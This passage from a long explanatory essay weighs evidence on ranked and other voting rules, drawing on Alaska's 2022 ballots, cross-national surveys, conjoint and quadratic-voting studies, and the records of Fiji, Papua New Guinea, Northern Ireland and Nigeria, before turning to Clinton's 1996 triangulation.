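Incomplete rankings rarely seem to matter either. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) describes several ways of filling in the missing choices in 110 elections, and the winner stayed the same in 107 of them. Limiting how many candidates people may rank can do some harm. If voters could rank only two candidates, the Condorcet winner would have lost four of the 132 single-winner elections in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023). If they could rank three, the Condorcet winner would have lost one. But in 95 of Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, the winner finished with less than half of all the votes cast, because so many ballots ranked only candidates who had been eliminated.

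One reason for the lack of cycles is that candidates tend to line up from left to right. In Alaska, only 2 per cent of voters ranked Palin first and Peltola second, and 2.5 per cent ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Everyone else's ballot fits an order with Begich in the middle. Foley and Maskin report that rankings came close enough to a single line to produce a Condorcet winner in all 100 state and federal elections they cite from Maine and Alaska.

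### Surveys of voters in other countries

Few countries use ranked ballots, so researchers build rankings from surveys. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) uses surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like. When someone rated one party higher than another, the paper counts that as a vote for the first over the other. It ranks parties without a rating last.

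They found no cycles in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections (Peru in 2011). That cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Replacing each missing rating with the party's median rating barely changed the number of cycles, but it sometimes changed which party was the Condorcet winner.

These Condorcet winners lose far more often than those on American ballots. *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the Condorcet winner became the largest party in 61 per cent of elections under proportional representation, 68 per cent under plurality and 82 per cent under mixed systems. In the Netherlands in 2010, the Condorcet winner, Democrats 66, came sixth with 7 per cent of the vote. In Switzerland in 2011, the Swiss People's Party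 won the most votes but would have lost to every other party head-to-head.

Coalition bargaining corrects much of this. The Condorcet winner joined the government after about nine in ten parliamentary elections, whatever the electoral system. To tell whether a broadly acceptable party gets power, it therefore helps to look at which parties govern as well as which comes first.

### What rankings leave out

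A ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, and in Alaska a small difference in intensity would have been enough to put Peltola ahead of Begich on total utility. Peltola had the higher total if the people who preferred her to Begich cared on average more than 1.11 times as much as those who preferred Begich (87,859 ÷ 79,451). If the people who ranked only Palin are assumed to split between Begich and Peltola in the same proportions as Palin's other supporters, that figure rises to 1.31. A difference of either size is quite plausible. The 47,407 people who ranked Peltola first and Begich second may have liked both, or may have found Begich only slightly less bad than Palin. Because rankings don't show intensity, McCune and Wilson leave total utility out of their analysis of real ballots.

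Rankings don't determine who would get the most approvals either. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) used the ballots and assumptions about voters' behaviour to estimate results under other rules. Peltola would probably have won under approval voting, though this was far from certain, and Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting. So which candidate had the most support arguably depends on how support is measured.

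Ballots also don't show why voters ranked a candidate highly. Begich beat Palin by a wide margin, but Palin was a nationally known and polarising figure, and many of those voters may have been voting against her personally. The argument about courting factions needs evidence that voters responded to concessions. Ballots cover only the platforms on offer, so the rarity of cycles doesn't show that no other bundle of policies could have beaten the winner's.

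Ratings like those in the election surveys help measure how strongly people prefer one party to another. Someone who rates two parties 10 and 9 probably has less at stake than someone who rates them 10 and 0, although each counts as one vote once researchers convert the ratings into rankings. Adding up the ratings would give a rough estimate of total utility if everyone used the scale in the same way. But people are rating the whole party, including its leader and history, not just its policies.

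### Choosing between randomly assembled platforms

Researchers use conjoint experiments to separate support for policies from support for politicians. Each respondent sees two imaginary platforms. A computer randomly chooses each platform's position on every issue, and sometimes the candidate's party, age or sex. The respondent picks one platform, then repeats the task with new pairs. Because the positions are random, platforms with a given promise are on average like those without it in every other way, so the difference in how often people choose the two kinds is the average effect of the promise.

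In *Measuring Voters' Multidimensional Policy Preferences with Conjoint Analysis*, Horiuchi, Smith and Yamamoto (2018) asked respondents to choose between imaginary manifestos that mixed the parties' real positions from Japan's 2014 general election. From these choices, they estimated the effect of each position and ranked whole manifestos by popularity. The Liberal Democratic Party had won about 61 per cent of the seats with 33 per cent of the party-list vote, and politicians and the media described the result as a mandate for its policies. The researchers found important differences between voters' preferences and this supposed mandate. A party can evidently win without having the most popular set of policies, perhaps because voters trust it more or see no credible alternative.

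The average effect is easy to misread because it can be positive for a feature that most people oppose, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* The three-project electorate, where each project is worth 5 to its own faction and −2 to everyone else, shows how this can happen. Suppose these voters take part in an experiment that randomly includes or leaves out each project.

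- Members of faction A always choose the platform with A's project when only one of the two has it. Including it raises their chance of choosing a platform from 25 to 75 per cent.
- Members of B and C care most about their own project. A's project can affect their choice only when both platforms treat their own project alike. Including it lowers their chance of choosing a platform from about 59 to 41 per cent.

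The average effect is (50 − 18.75 − 18.75) ÷ 3, or about +4 percentage points. A researcher might report that voters favour A's project, even though it would lose a separate vote by two to one.

The figure is positive because it combines how many people want the project with how often the project decides their choice. The experiment is in effect a Borda count over all possible platforms. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik also show how to calculate limits on the share of people who favour a feature. With three yes-or-no issues, separable preferences and an average effect of 4 points, that share could be from 27 to 87 per cent.

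The average effect responds to intensity, but it is only a crude guide to total utility. In this example it has the right sign, because each project raises the total by 1. If the harm to the others rises to 3, each project lowers the total and the average effect falls to about −2 points. But the effect is the same +4 points whether the harm is 0.1 or 2.4, because nobody's choices change enough to affect it. If members of B and C had twice as much at stake on every issue, they would still make the same choices, so the average effect would still be positive even though A's project would lower the total by 3.

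Bansak and colleagues (2023) defend the measure in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* because it estimates how a feature changes a candidate's expected vote share. That is correct when the candidate and the opponent both have random platforms. A real opponent can respond, and in the three-project case would win by copying the platform and dropping A's project. Researchers testing a bundle of concessions should therefore also show people the complete bundle next to the rivals most likely to beat it, starting with the same bundle minus one concession, and count how many choose each.

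Respondents in these experiments see every position at once, which voters in a campaign rarely do. So the results may overstate how much a promise helps a candidate who must first get voters to notice it.

### Moderates with strong opinions

Surveys also raise doubts about the idea that a compromise candidate should take the middle position on everything. Ahler and Broockman (2018), in *The Delegate Paradox*, point out that people who look moderate on average often hold strong left-wing views on some issues and strong right-wing views on others. Suppose a voter is at 1 on taxes and 7 on immigration, on a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right), which averages to 4, the centre. A candidate at 4 on both issues is 3 points away on each, or 6 in total. A candidate at 1 on both agrees with the voter on taxes and is 6 points away on immigration, so the total is the same. If this voter cares more about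 taxes, the consistently left-wing candidate is the better choice.

Ahler and Broockman found that members of the US House would still look polarised if they matched their constituents' views as closely as possible. Current members nearly always represented their constituencies better than less polarised alternatives would have. In their experiments, even moderate citizens usually preferred politicians who seemed polarised to many less polarised ones.

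This supports the argument's third step better than the usual example of a centrist does. In the example, the best candidate is at 1 on taxes and 7 on immigration, giving the voter what they want on both. But researchers disagree about how many voters are like this. *Moderates* (Fowler and colleagues, 2023) separated people with centrist views from those who answer carelessly or whose views don't fit a single left–right scale. It found that many American moderates really are centrists, and that they respond especially strongly to what candidates offer. A candidate therefore needs local surveys with a range of positions on each issue, because a single left–right score would put centrists and voters with mixed views in the same place.

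### Making respondents ration their votes

The simplest way to measure intensity is to ask people how important each issue is to them. But they can call as many issues as they like very important, so many people say it about everything. Some surveys therefore give each respondent a budget of credits to spend on votes for or against several proposals. In quadratic voting, one vote on a proposal takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and so on.

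The rising price gives people a reason to spread their votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose someone has 100 credits and two proposals are worth 3 and 4 to them. They do best to buy 6 votes for the first and 8 for the second, for 36 + 64 = 100 credits. If every vote cost 1 credit, they would do best to put all 100 on the second proposal, and nobody could tell that they cared almost as much about the first.

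The method gives the right answer for the three projects in both cases. If the other factions lose 2 from a project, each member of the project's own faction buys about 8.7 votes for it and each member of the others buys about 3.5 against, so it passes. If they lose 3, each member of its own faction buys about 7.6 votes for it and each member of the others buys about 4.6 against, so it fails.

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot and colleagues (2017) compared ordinary agree–disagree questions with a budget of votes in a survey of more than 4,500 Americans. Many answers to the agree–disagree questions clustered at the ends of the scale. Answers were much more spread out when people had a budget of votes, which made it possible to distinguish those who cared intensely from those who merely agreed.

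Casella and Sanchez (2022) then asked whether counting such votes would improve decisions. For *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, they surveyed two samples of Californians about four proposals prepared for the state's 2016 ballot and used the answers to simulate thousands of elections. They tested quadratic voting and a simpler system that gives people extra votes to use where they like. Both systems sometimes let minorities with strong feelings win, and both raised average welfare compared with majority voting. Quadratic voting raised it more, but also produced more cases in which a minority won and total welfare fell.

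A budget shows which issues matter most to each person, but not who has more at stake. Someone to whom the two proposals are worth 0.3 and 0.4 would also buy 6 and 8 votes. Comparing people's stakes requires information from outside the survey, such as the income each would gain or lose, the hours a rail line would save them, or what they would give up to get their way. For a narrow result like Begich's lead over Peltola, the comparison would have to be accurate to within about a tenth. A rough comparison may be enough for a concession that harms most people very little and greatly improves a few people's lives.

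## Comparing the record of divided societies

Ballots and surveys show what voters think of the platforms they are offered, but not whether a different voting rule would have changed those platforms. Some evidence comes from countries divided by ethnicity, religion or clan, because a few of them chose a voting rule to make politicians seek votes from rival groups.

Such a rule could make campaigns less hostile, help moderate candidates win more seats, and lead governments to adopt policies with wider support. The argument about courting factions depends on the last effect, which may not occur even in a country with peaceful campaigns or moderate winners.

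### Horowitz's proposal and Lijphart's alternative

Donald Horowitz recommended instant runoff for divided societies. Suppose 88 per cent of a constituency's voters belong to one ethnic group and 12 per cent to another. The larger group has a hard-line party with 46 per cent of the vote and a moderate party with 42. Under plurality, the hard-liners win. Under instant runoff, the smaller group's candidate is eliminated, and if that candidate's voters rank the moderate party second, it wins by 54 to 46. The moderate party therefore has a reason to offer the minority concessions. Horowitz also expected moderate parties to trade preferences with each other more easily, because they can compromise on ethnic questions, and he thought alliances built on such compromises would last into government.

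The example depends on two conditions that Horowitz set. The constituency has to be mixed, though a minority of 10 to 12 per cent may be enough. The larger group also needs more than one party, because a single party with the support of the other 88 per cent could ignore the minority.

Arend Lijphart instead proposes electing legislators by proportional representation from party lists, so that each group wins seats in line with its numbers. The groups' leaders would then govern together, and each could veto decisions on vital matters. Critics reply that elections under this system merely count the members of each ethnic group, and that leaders have no reason to compromise until after the vote.

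Fraenkel and Grofman (2004), in *A Neo-Downsian Model of the Alternative Vote*, questioned whether instant runoff favours moderates even in theory. They put four parties on a line, one radical and one moderate for each of two groups. *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?* (Fraenkel and Grofman, 2006) tests the theory in Fiji and gives this example of what can go wrong.

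| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Radical Fijian | Moderate Fijian | Moderate Indian | Radical Indian |
| 21% | Moderate Fijian | Radical Fijian | Moderate Indian | Radical Indian |
| 34% | Moderate Indian | Radical Indian | Moderate Fijian | Radical Fijian |
| 15% | Radical Indian | Moderate Indian | Moderate Fijian | Radical Fijian |

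The moderate parties together have 55 per cent of first choices. The radical Indian party drops out first, and its votes take the moderate Indian party to 49 per cent. The moderate Fijian party drops out next, and its votes go to the radical Fijian party, which wins by 51 to 49. Plurality voting would have elected the moderate Indian party, while a Condorcet method would have elected the moderate Fijian party, which beats the radical Fijian party by 70 to 30 and each of the others by 51 to 49.

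The radicals win here because the moderate Fijian party's supporters prefer radicals of their own group to moderates of the other. Fraenkel and Grofman conclude that instant runoff reliably helps moderates only if most voters already support them and rankings follow the ethnic line. Horowitz replied in *The alternative vote and interethnic moderation* (2004) that their model rests on extreme assumptions unrelated to how parties and voters behave in such societies. In Buisseret and Prato's model, ranked ballots pose a different danger. They can narrow a campaign when one group's second choices are already safe.

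### Fiji from 1999 to 2006

Fiji was the first country to adopt instant runoff for its national legislature in order to manage ethnic conflict. In the 1990s about 52 per cent of its people were indigenous Fijians and 44 per cent were Indian. After a coup in 1987, a new constitution reserved the office of prime minister for an indigenous Fijian. The coup's leader, Sitiveni Rabuka, later worked with the main Indian opposition leader, Jai Ram Reddy, to replace that constitution. A review commission heard from both Horowitz and Lijphart and largely followed Horowitz on the voting rule.

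The 1997 constitution had 25 open seats, in which everyone voted together, and 46 seats reserved for voters of particular ethnic groups. The commission had wanted 45 open seats and 25 reserved ones. Nearly all the open constituencies were mixed, and 21 parties stood in the first election, so Horowitz's two conditions held at least in the open seats.

Voters could either rank at least 75 per cent of the candidates themselves or tick one party and let that party's officials decide the rest of the ranking. Politicians wanted the second option because they doubted that their supporters would rank candidates from the other group. In 1999, 92 per cent of voters ticked a party.

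Two multi-ethnic alliances formed. Rabuka's SVT and Reddy's National Federation Party ran together on their constitutional compromise. In the other alliance, Mahendra Chaudhry's mainly Indian Fiji Labour Party joined with two indigenous Fijian parties. Its members exchanged preferences to remove the government, but had not agreed on who should be prime minister or on the leasing of Fijian-owned land. The count in Nadroga, an open constituency, shows how well the exchange worked.

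| Party | First count | Second count | Third count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVT | 6,377 | 6,396 | 6,411 |
| Labour | 6,239 | 6,255 | 7,906 |
| Fijian Association (allied with Labour) | 1,667 | 1,667 | Out |
| National Federation (allied with the SVT) | 35 | Out | |

Of the 1,667 votes for the Fijian Association Party, 1,651 went to Labour, which overtook the SVT and won. Such near-unanimity is to be expected when officials fill in the rankings, so it is weak evidence of what the voters themselves thought of Labour.

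Labour won 37 of the 71 seats, a majority, although it had less than 2 per cent of the indigenous Fijian vote. Thirteen of those seats depended on transfers. In five of them, the transfers came from a party of Fijian hard-liners that opposed the new constitution but had placed Labour above the SVT on its lists. In the Lami constituency, Labour won at the ninth count on that party's seventh preferences. Of the two parties that had negotiated the constitution, the SVT won eight seats and the other won none.

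Chaudhry became Fiji's first Indian prime minister and appointed a cabinet made up mostly of indigenous Fijians. Horowitz called the new system a success, writing that its incentives "were weak, but they had a powerful effect". In *Electoral Systems for Divided Societies*, Reilly (2002) also studied Fiji as a case of how ranked ballots affect conflict. Supporters could point out that parties from both communities had negotiated deals before the campaign, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

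The alliance began to split within days, as Labour's Fijian partners objected to an Indian prime minister. Some of their legislators and activists joined the campaign to remove Chaudhry. In May 2000, a year after he took office, a group led by George Speight overthrew the government. The courts later restored the constitution, and Fiji voted again in August 2001.

This time the moderate parties campaigned together and openly appealed to the purpose of the voting rule, but they did much worse. The SDL, a new indigenous Fijian party that opposed the 1997 constitution, won the election, and Speight won a seat from prison. The SDL won twelve open seats on transfers. In eight of them, its margin of victory came from moderate parties, which had often ranked it second to last and Labour last. In its three closest wins, the deciding votes came from the Indian-backed National Federation Party.

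Fraenkel and Grofman calculate that moderate parties won 23 seats in 1999 with 48.7 per cent of first preferences, and three seats in 2001 with 21.3 per cent. Under proportional allocation they would have won about 35 and 15 seats respectively, though parties and voters might have behaved differently under another rule. In 1999, half of all transferred votes in the open seats went from moderate to radical parties and 15 per cent went from radical to moderate parties. In 2001 the figures were 40 and 12 per cent.

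The 1999 figures depend on counting Labour as radical. Fraenkel and Grofman classified parties mainly by their attitude to the constitution, and they describe Labour as the more militant wing of Indian politics. But Chaudhry had signed the final constitutional proposal, and his party campaigned on the cost of living and avoided ethnic questions. If Labour was moderate, many of the transfers counted as "moderate to radical" were what Horowitz wanted. The 2001 result is much harder to defend in this way.

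Horowitz warned before the first election that Fiji had too few open seats and that those seats were not ethnically mixed enough. Fraenkel and Grofman answer that the reserved seats did not stop parties from making deals across ethnic lines in the open seats, where transfers between ethnic groups made up 70 per cent of all transfers in 1999 and nearly half in 2001. In *The Failure of the Alternative Vote as a Tool for Ethnic Moderation*, Fraenkel says Horowitz later retreated from his earlier claims. Horowitz's complaint still has some merit, because a party that wins most of its seats in reserved constituencies has little to lose in them by taking a hard line.

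Fiji used instant runoff once more, in May 2006. The SDL won 36 seats and Labour 31, while the National Federation Party won about 6 per cent of the vote and no seats. The SDL then brought Labour into the cabinet, as the constitution's power-sharing clause required, but the army seized power in December. In *Failure of AV and case for PR, Fiji* (2006), Arms argued that instant runoff had neither united the country nor given parties a fair share of seats. A constitution introduced under military rule in 2013 replaced instant runoff with proportional representation. Under that system, Rabuka and the National Federation Party, the losing allies of 1999, again agreed to work together and took office with a third party's support after the December 2022 election.

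Fiji's record therefore differs across the three outcomes. The 1999 campaign was less ethnic than earlier ones, with an ethnically mixed alliance on each side. Moderates won few seats, even relative to their share of the vote. The winning alliance of 1999 had avoided the questions that most divided its supporters, and its preference deals did not provide it with widely supported policies on them once it was in office.

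### Papua New Guinea under three rules

Papua New Guinea has hundreds of languages. The groups that matter in most elections are clans, none of which is large enough to win a majority in a constituency. The country has used instant runoff, then plurality, then a limited form of instant runoff, which makes it easier to compare these voting systems.

Papua New Guinea began with instant runoff, which it used in the elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, before independence from Australia. Reilly found these elections more cooperative and less violent than later ones. But Australia largely ran them, so the voting rule is only one possible explanation for the difference.

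From 1977 to 2002 the country used plurality voting. Many clans each put up a candidate, so a small, loyal following could be enough to win. In 2002 the median winner had 16 per cent of the vote. The ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, describes how candidates also learned to divide a large clan's votes by paying or encouraging others to stand. Election violence killed about 100 people in 2002.

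Limited preferential voting replaced plurality after that election. Each voter ranks three candidates, and the count works as in instant runoff. Its supporters hoped that candidates would ask other clans for second and third preferences and govern for more people once elected. In *What has limited preferential voting changed in Papua New Guinea?*, Wood, Laveil and Kabuni (2022) used the elections of 2007, 2012 and 2017 to examine whether either hope was met.

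At first, campaigns became safer. Candidates' supporters could travel into a rival's territory by explaining that they wanted only second or third preferences. The first by-elections were peaceful and the 2007 election was much less violent than the one in 2002, though this was partly due to extra security. But in 2017 election violence killed more than 200 people, nearly 70 of them during the campaign. Wood and colleagues still think, very tentatively, that the violence would have been worse under plurality voting. They point to a general rise in crime and to the money that legislators control, which had made seats far more valuable.

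Sources disagree about the 2022 election. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported 28 deaths in the campaign and fewer than 50 in total at the time of writing, and gave some of the credit to candidates who worked together for preferences. An article in The Conversation found little sign that candidates had changed their behaviour and said some still tried to keep rivals out of their territory. *Election integrity from the bottom up* (Thompson 2025) repeats a description of 2022 as the most violent election since independence. The death counts don't support that description, unless it refers to damage and disorder or to deaths after the Lowy count.

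The new rule also changed fewer results than its supporters might have expected. In 199 contests in 2012 and 2017, the candidate with the most first preferences won 74 per cent of the time, and one of the top two won 93 per cent of the time. Still, transfers changed the winner in about a quarter of contests, which is a lot by international standards. In 2012, Loujaya Toni, one of the few women ever elected to the national parliament, won the seat of Lae from fifth place on first preferences. On average, though, winners who came from behind on transfers were similar in age and education to those who had led from the start.

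Winners now have a larger share of voters behind them, because the total includes second and third preferences. Wood and colleagues found almost no signs that winners serve more people as a result. Sitting members win re-election about as often as before, and ministers change jobs as often as ever. In focus groups across six provinces, most participants described their representatives as selfish and absent. Voters have started selling their second and third preferences as well as their first.

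The kind of support that candidates compete for may explain why. Wood and Laveil (2026) observe in *Puzzles and predictions* that few people vote on national issues and that most choose whoever seems most likely to provide money or projects for their family or community. Candidates in such an electorate court another clan by including it when they distribute favours. That could raise total utility if the money did more good when spread more widely, but nobody has measured whether legislators spread it more widely now.

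Wood, Laveil and Kabuni (2021) report in *Should PNG abandon Limited Preferential Voting?* that a member of parliament proposed returning to plurality voting in August 2021. The limited preferential system was still in use in March 2026. Preparations for the 2027 election have focused on the electoral roll and on stopping people from voting more than once. Tawanakoro (2026) reports in *Marape says new electoral chief will support PNG vote reforms* that the government has appointed Nicole Haley, an anthropologist who helped document the 2017 election, to run the Electoral Commission. Any effect of the voting rule will be easier to see if more ballots are genuine.

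### Northern Ireland before and after 1998

Northern Ireland uses the single transferable vote, a ranked-ballot system for constituencies with several seats. A candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat. Votes above the quota and votes for eliminated candidates pass to the voters' next choices. With *n* seats, the quota is just over 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes, which is about 14 per cent for six seats and 17 per cent for five.

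Those figures are why the system rewards appeals to rivals less than instant runoff does, since instant runoff requires a majority at the final count. A unionist in a mixed constituency can usually reach a seventh of the vote without nationalist support. Preferences from the other community matter mainly for the last seat or two.

Britain brought the system back in 1973 to give the mainly Catholic nationalist minority a fair share of seats and, it hoped, to help moderates. Unionists who opposed sharing power won more seats in the new Assembly than those who accepted it. The moderates still formed a government in January 1974, when Brian Faulkner's unionists joined the nationalist SDLP and the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither community. The parties agreed on this coalition after the election, so it was closer to Lijphart's model than to Horowitz's. A month later, in a plurality election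 to the British Parliament, unionist opponents of the agreement won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats with 51 per cent of the vote. In May a strike by loyalist workers brought the government down. Horowitz blamed the weak incentives of the transferable vote for the absence of multi-ethnic coalitions in these years.

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 kept the transferable vote and combined it with the kind of guarantees Lijphart favored. Parties receive ministries in proportion to their seats, and important decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists in the Assembly. The table compares the first election under the agreement with the most recent one.

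| Party | Votes in 1998 | Seats in 1998 | Votes in 2022 | Seats in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulster Unionist (more moderate unionist) | 21% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| SDLP (more moderate nationalist) | 22% | 22% | 9% | 9% |
| Alliance (neither) | 6% | 6% | 14% | 19% |
| Democratic Unionist | 18% | 19% | 21% | 28% |
| Sinn Féin | 18% | 17% | 29% | 30% |

In 1998, transfers helped the Ulster Unionists, who supported the agreement, win more seats than the SDLP despite receiving fewer first preferences. That helped moderates at a critical time, but it hardly shows a consistent pattern. By 2003 the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin had overtaken their moderate rivals, and they have remained ahead.

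The 2022 result shows how transfers can help both the centre and a large hard-line party. Alliance gained because supporters of several parties ranked it. Traditional Unionist Voice, which is further from the centre than the Democratic Unionists, won nearly 8 per cent of first preferences but only one of 90 seats. Transfers from its eliminated candidates probably helped the Democratic Unionists, who won a much larger share of seats than of votes.

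Campaigns in Northern Ireland are far less dangerous than in the 1970s, but the main paramilitary ceasefires came before the 1998 election, so the voting rule can't have caused them. The two larger parties did moderate in one important respect. Sinn Féin accepted the police service, the Democratic Unionists agreed to share power with Sinn Féin, and the two formed a government in 2007. The power-sharing guarantees gave them a strong reason to do so, since a party that refused would have kept itself out of office as well as its opponents. But the guarantees may also encourage people to vote for the toughest negotiator on their side, because each community can expect a place in government whoever represents it.

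Governments under Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement need support from both unionists and nationalists, so their decisions should have wider backing than those of a simple majority. But either side can also prevent any government from working, as happened most recently from February 2022 to February 2024. A veto protects people who feel strongly, but a party with only a minor objection can use it too.

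### Nigeria's requirement of support across the country

Nigeria elects its president without ranked ballots. Under its constitution, the winner needs the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the votes in each of two thirds of the states. If nobody qualifies, two candidates go to a second election under the same test. If that fails too, a simple majority decides a third. Kenya and Indonesia have adopted related rules.

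The requirement to win a quarter of the vote in two thirds of the states was meant to stop a candidate from winning on the votes of one region. Extra votes in a state where the candidate already has 60 per cent add only to the national total, but in a state where the candidate has 23 per cent, a few more can also help pass the test. But the test requires little support in any one state. If all states cast the same number of votes, a candidate could pass with a sixth of the national vote, by winning a quarter in two thirds of the states and nothing elsewhere. Three quarters of the voters in every state might prefer someone else. The test also applies to states rather than ethnic groups, so a candidate can pass it in a mixed state without any votes from its minorities.

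The first election under the rule, in 1979, almost failed to produce a winner. Shehu Shagari, a northern Muslim, had chosen a Christian from the east as his running mate, and his party promised to share its leading posts among regions. He won 34 per cent of the national vote and at least a quarter of the vote in 12 of the 19 states. Two thirds of 19 is 12⅔, and in a thirteenth state, Kano, he had about 20 per cent. The electoral commission decided that he needed only a quarter of two thirds of Kano's votes, or about 17 per cent, and the Supreme Court upheld his victory. Shagari won again in 1983 in an election that his opponents called rigged, and the army removed him at the end of that year.

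Muhammadu Buhari's career since the return of civilian rule in 1999 fits the incentive that the state requirement was meant to create. In 2011 he won about 12 million votes, mostly in the north, and lost to Goodluck Jonathan by 59 to 32 per cent. His party then merged with others, including one strong in the south-west, and he chose a running mate from that region. In 2015 he won with 54 per cent and became the first opposition candidate to defeat a sitting Nigerian president. But after such a large defeat in 2011, he would have needed southern allies under plurality as well, so it is hard to tell how much the state requirement contributed.

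Bola Tinubu won in 2023 with less than 37 per cent of the vote. He passed the test in more than the 24 states required, while neither of his two main rivals did. The rule therefore favoured the candidate with the widest spread of support, even though most voters had chosen someone else. The rule will apply again at the election due in early 2027.

Of the three outcomes, the record is strongest for the make-up of the winning ticket. Presidents have needed allies from several regions, and Nigeria's constitution also requires them to appoint at least one minister from every state. This is better evidence that regions share office than that the winner is moderate. Elections have not been reliably peaceful. After the 2011 vote, riots and reprisals in the north killed more than 800 people, even though Jonathan had easily passed the test of regional support. Sharing posts also does not show that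 policies have wide support, because regional leaders can benefit from a ministry while most people in their region get little.

### What the deals needed in order to work

The table sets out how far each country met four conditions that Horowitz's mechanism seems to need.

| Condition | Fiji | Papua New Guinea | Northern Ireland | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a seat takes votes from several groups | In the open seats, 25 of 71 | Usually, because clans are small | Seldom, because quotas are low | Usually, for the presidency |
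| Groups have more than one party or candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Voters rank candidates from other groups | Party officials mostly did so for them | Yes, sometimes for payment | Seldom between unionists and nationalists, more often for Alliance | No rankings |
| Deals last after the election | No | Seldom in national politics | With legal guarantees, and several collapses | Partly, through cabinet posts |

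A mixed constituency is not enough to make candidates court minorities if they can win without those votes. In Ogren's simulations of instant runoff, candidates had about a third as much incentive to appeal to the voters most opposed to them as to average voters. That incentive should be even weaker in most contests under a transferable vote with six seats.

Having several parties within each group can also hurt moderates. A party that responds to this competition by seeking votes outside the group gives its rivals a reason to accuse it of betrayal, as Fijian hard-liners accused Rabuka. And if the moderates are more divided than the hard-liners, instant runoff may eliminate them before they receive any transfers from the other ethnic group's voters.

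Fiji's party-ordered lists solved the problem of voters who would not rank candidates from the other community, but they also meant that parties no longer had to offer those voters something to win their second preferences. A party could get the preferences from officials instead, by offering them something such as the defeat of a common enemy. This is the clearest reason not to read Fiji's cross-ethnic transfers as evidence of wide support, and it also made Fiji a poor test of instant runoff with rankings that voters choose for themselves.

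Deals that cover only the election leave the hardest questions open. Labour and its partners agreed on how to defeat Rabuka but not on who should replace him. Northern Ireland's parties wrote down what each community would get and put it into law, and their arrangement has at least returned after each collapse. A candidate who claims to have bundled concessions should be able to show a similar list of what each faction gets, and give some reason why the others will still honour each concession after the vote.

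*The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting* (2017), by Fraenkel and John Coakley, makes the widest comparison. It covers seven divided places that have used ranked ballots, including the three here, and finds little support for the claim that such ballots encourage moderate parties. Compulsory rankings, party tickets and constituencies with few seats may sometimes help moderates, but they may instead help the larger parties or produce erratic results. Fraenkel had already spent years on one side of the dispute, but the finding agrees with the election results above.

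The voting rule may still have had an effect. Countries usually adopt such rules after a coup, a war or a violent election, so a simple comparison with calmer countries would make the rules look worse than they are. A fairer test would compare politicians within one country. This is possible in Papua New Guinea, where about a quarter of winners owe their seats to second and third preferences. Wood and colleagues have begun to collect data on whether these legislators behave differently in office from the rest.

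## Judging a party leader's move towards opponents' positions

People usually judge triangulation by the next election result. At best, that result shows whether the move won votes. It doesn't show whether the policy that followed had more total support than the alternatives.

### Counting the votes

Suppose a left-wing party promises longer prison sentences. For every 1,000 voters, 30 come over from right-wing parties, 40 leave for an allied left-wing party and 10 former supporters stay at home.

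| Movement | Party's vote | Vote of the party and its allies | Their lead over the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 from the right to the party | +30 | +30 | +60 |
| 40 from the party to its ally | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 from the party to abstention | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Total | −20 | +20 | +50 |

The party loses votes, but its bloc (the parties that would support the same government) gains them. Under proportional representation, that may be enough to make the party's leader prime minister. The party's own loss matters more under plurality. If all 30 converts come from the party's main rival, the party gains only 10 votes relative to that rival, and if only 20 of them do, it gains none.

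A convert from the other side counts twice in the last column, because the leader gains a vote and the opponent loses one. The move therefore improves the leader's margin as long as fewer than two supporters abstain for every convert.

These counts should be compared with what would have happened without the move. The previous election is a poor guide, since the economy and the opposing candidates also change. Surveys of the same people before and after the move are better, and experiments are better still.

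A fair assessment of the policy compares it with realistic alternatives, such as the existing law, the opponents' version, the leader's own earlier proposal and the new policy without its harshest part. It estimates what each faction gains or loses under each one. In all three cases below, the policy also affected people who couldn't vote, including children and many immigrants. Total utility as defined here leaves them out, so the assessment should report their gains and losses separately.

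### Clinton and the welfare law of 1996

Bill Clinton's Democrats lost both houses of Congress in November 1994. Clinton then turned to Dick Morris, a consultant who had worked for politicians of both parties. Morris wanted him to offer his own solutions on the Republicans' most popular issues, so that they could no longer win votes on them, and to fight the Republicans where they were unpopular. In June 1995 Clinton proposed balancing the budget within ten years, which angered many Democrats in Congress. But he refused Republican cuts to health programmes, education and environmental protection, even when the dispute shut down much of the government.

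Clinton vetoed two Republican welfare bills and signed a third in August 1996. The new law replaced a federal guarantee of cash aid for poor families with fixed grants to the states, work requirements and a general five-year limit on aid. House Democrats split 98 to 98 on the bill. Morris wrote in *Behind the Oval Office* (1997) that, according to a polling model, a third veto would have turned a 15-point victory into a 3-point defeat. An 18-point swing is hard to believe, because Clinton's standing had held up after the first two vetoes.

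Clinton won by 8.5 points. Exit polls give his share of the vote in each group.

| Voters | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43% | 49% |
| Liberals | 68% | 78% |
| Moderates | 47% | 57% |
| Conservatives | 18% | 20% |

Liberals who voted in 1996 did not desert Clinton. But the independent candidate Ross Perot's share of the vote fell from 19 to 8 per cent, which left more votes for both main candidates, and unemployment had fallen from 7.5 to 5.4 per cent since 1992. Turnout dropped from about 55 to 49 per cent of the voting-age population. Some disappointed Democrats may have stayed at home, although Clinton still received about 2.5 million more votes than in 1992. The Democrats did not win back either house of Congress. Triangulation didn't stop Clinton from winning re-election, but these figures can't show that he needed it to win.

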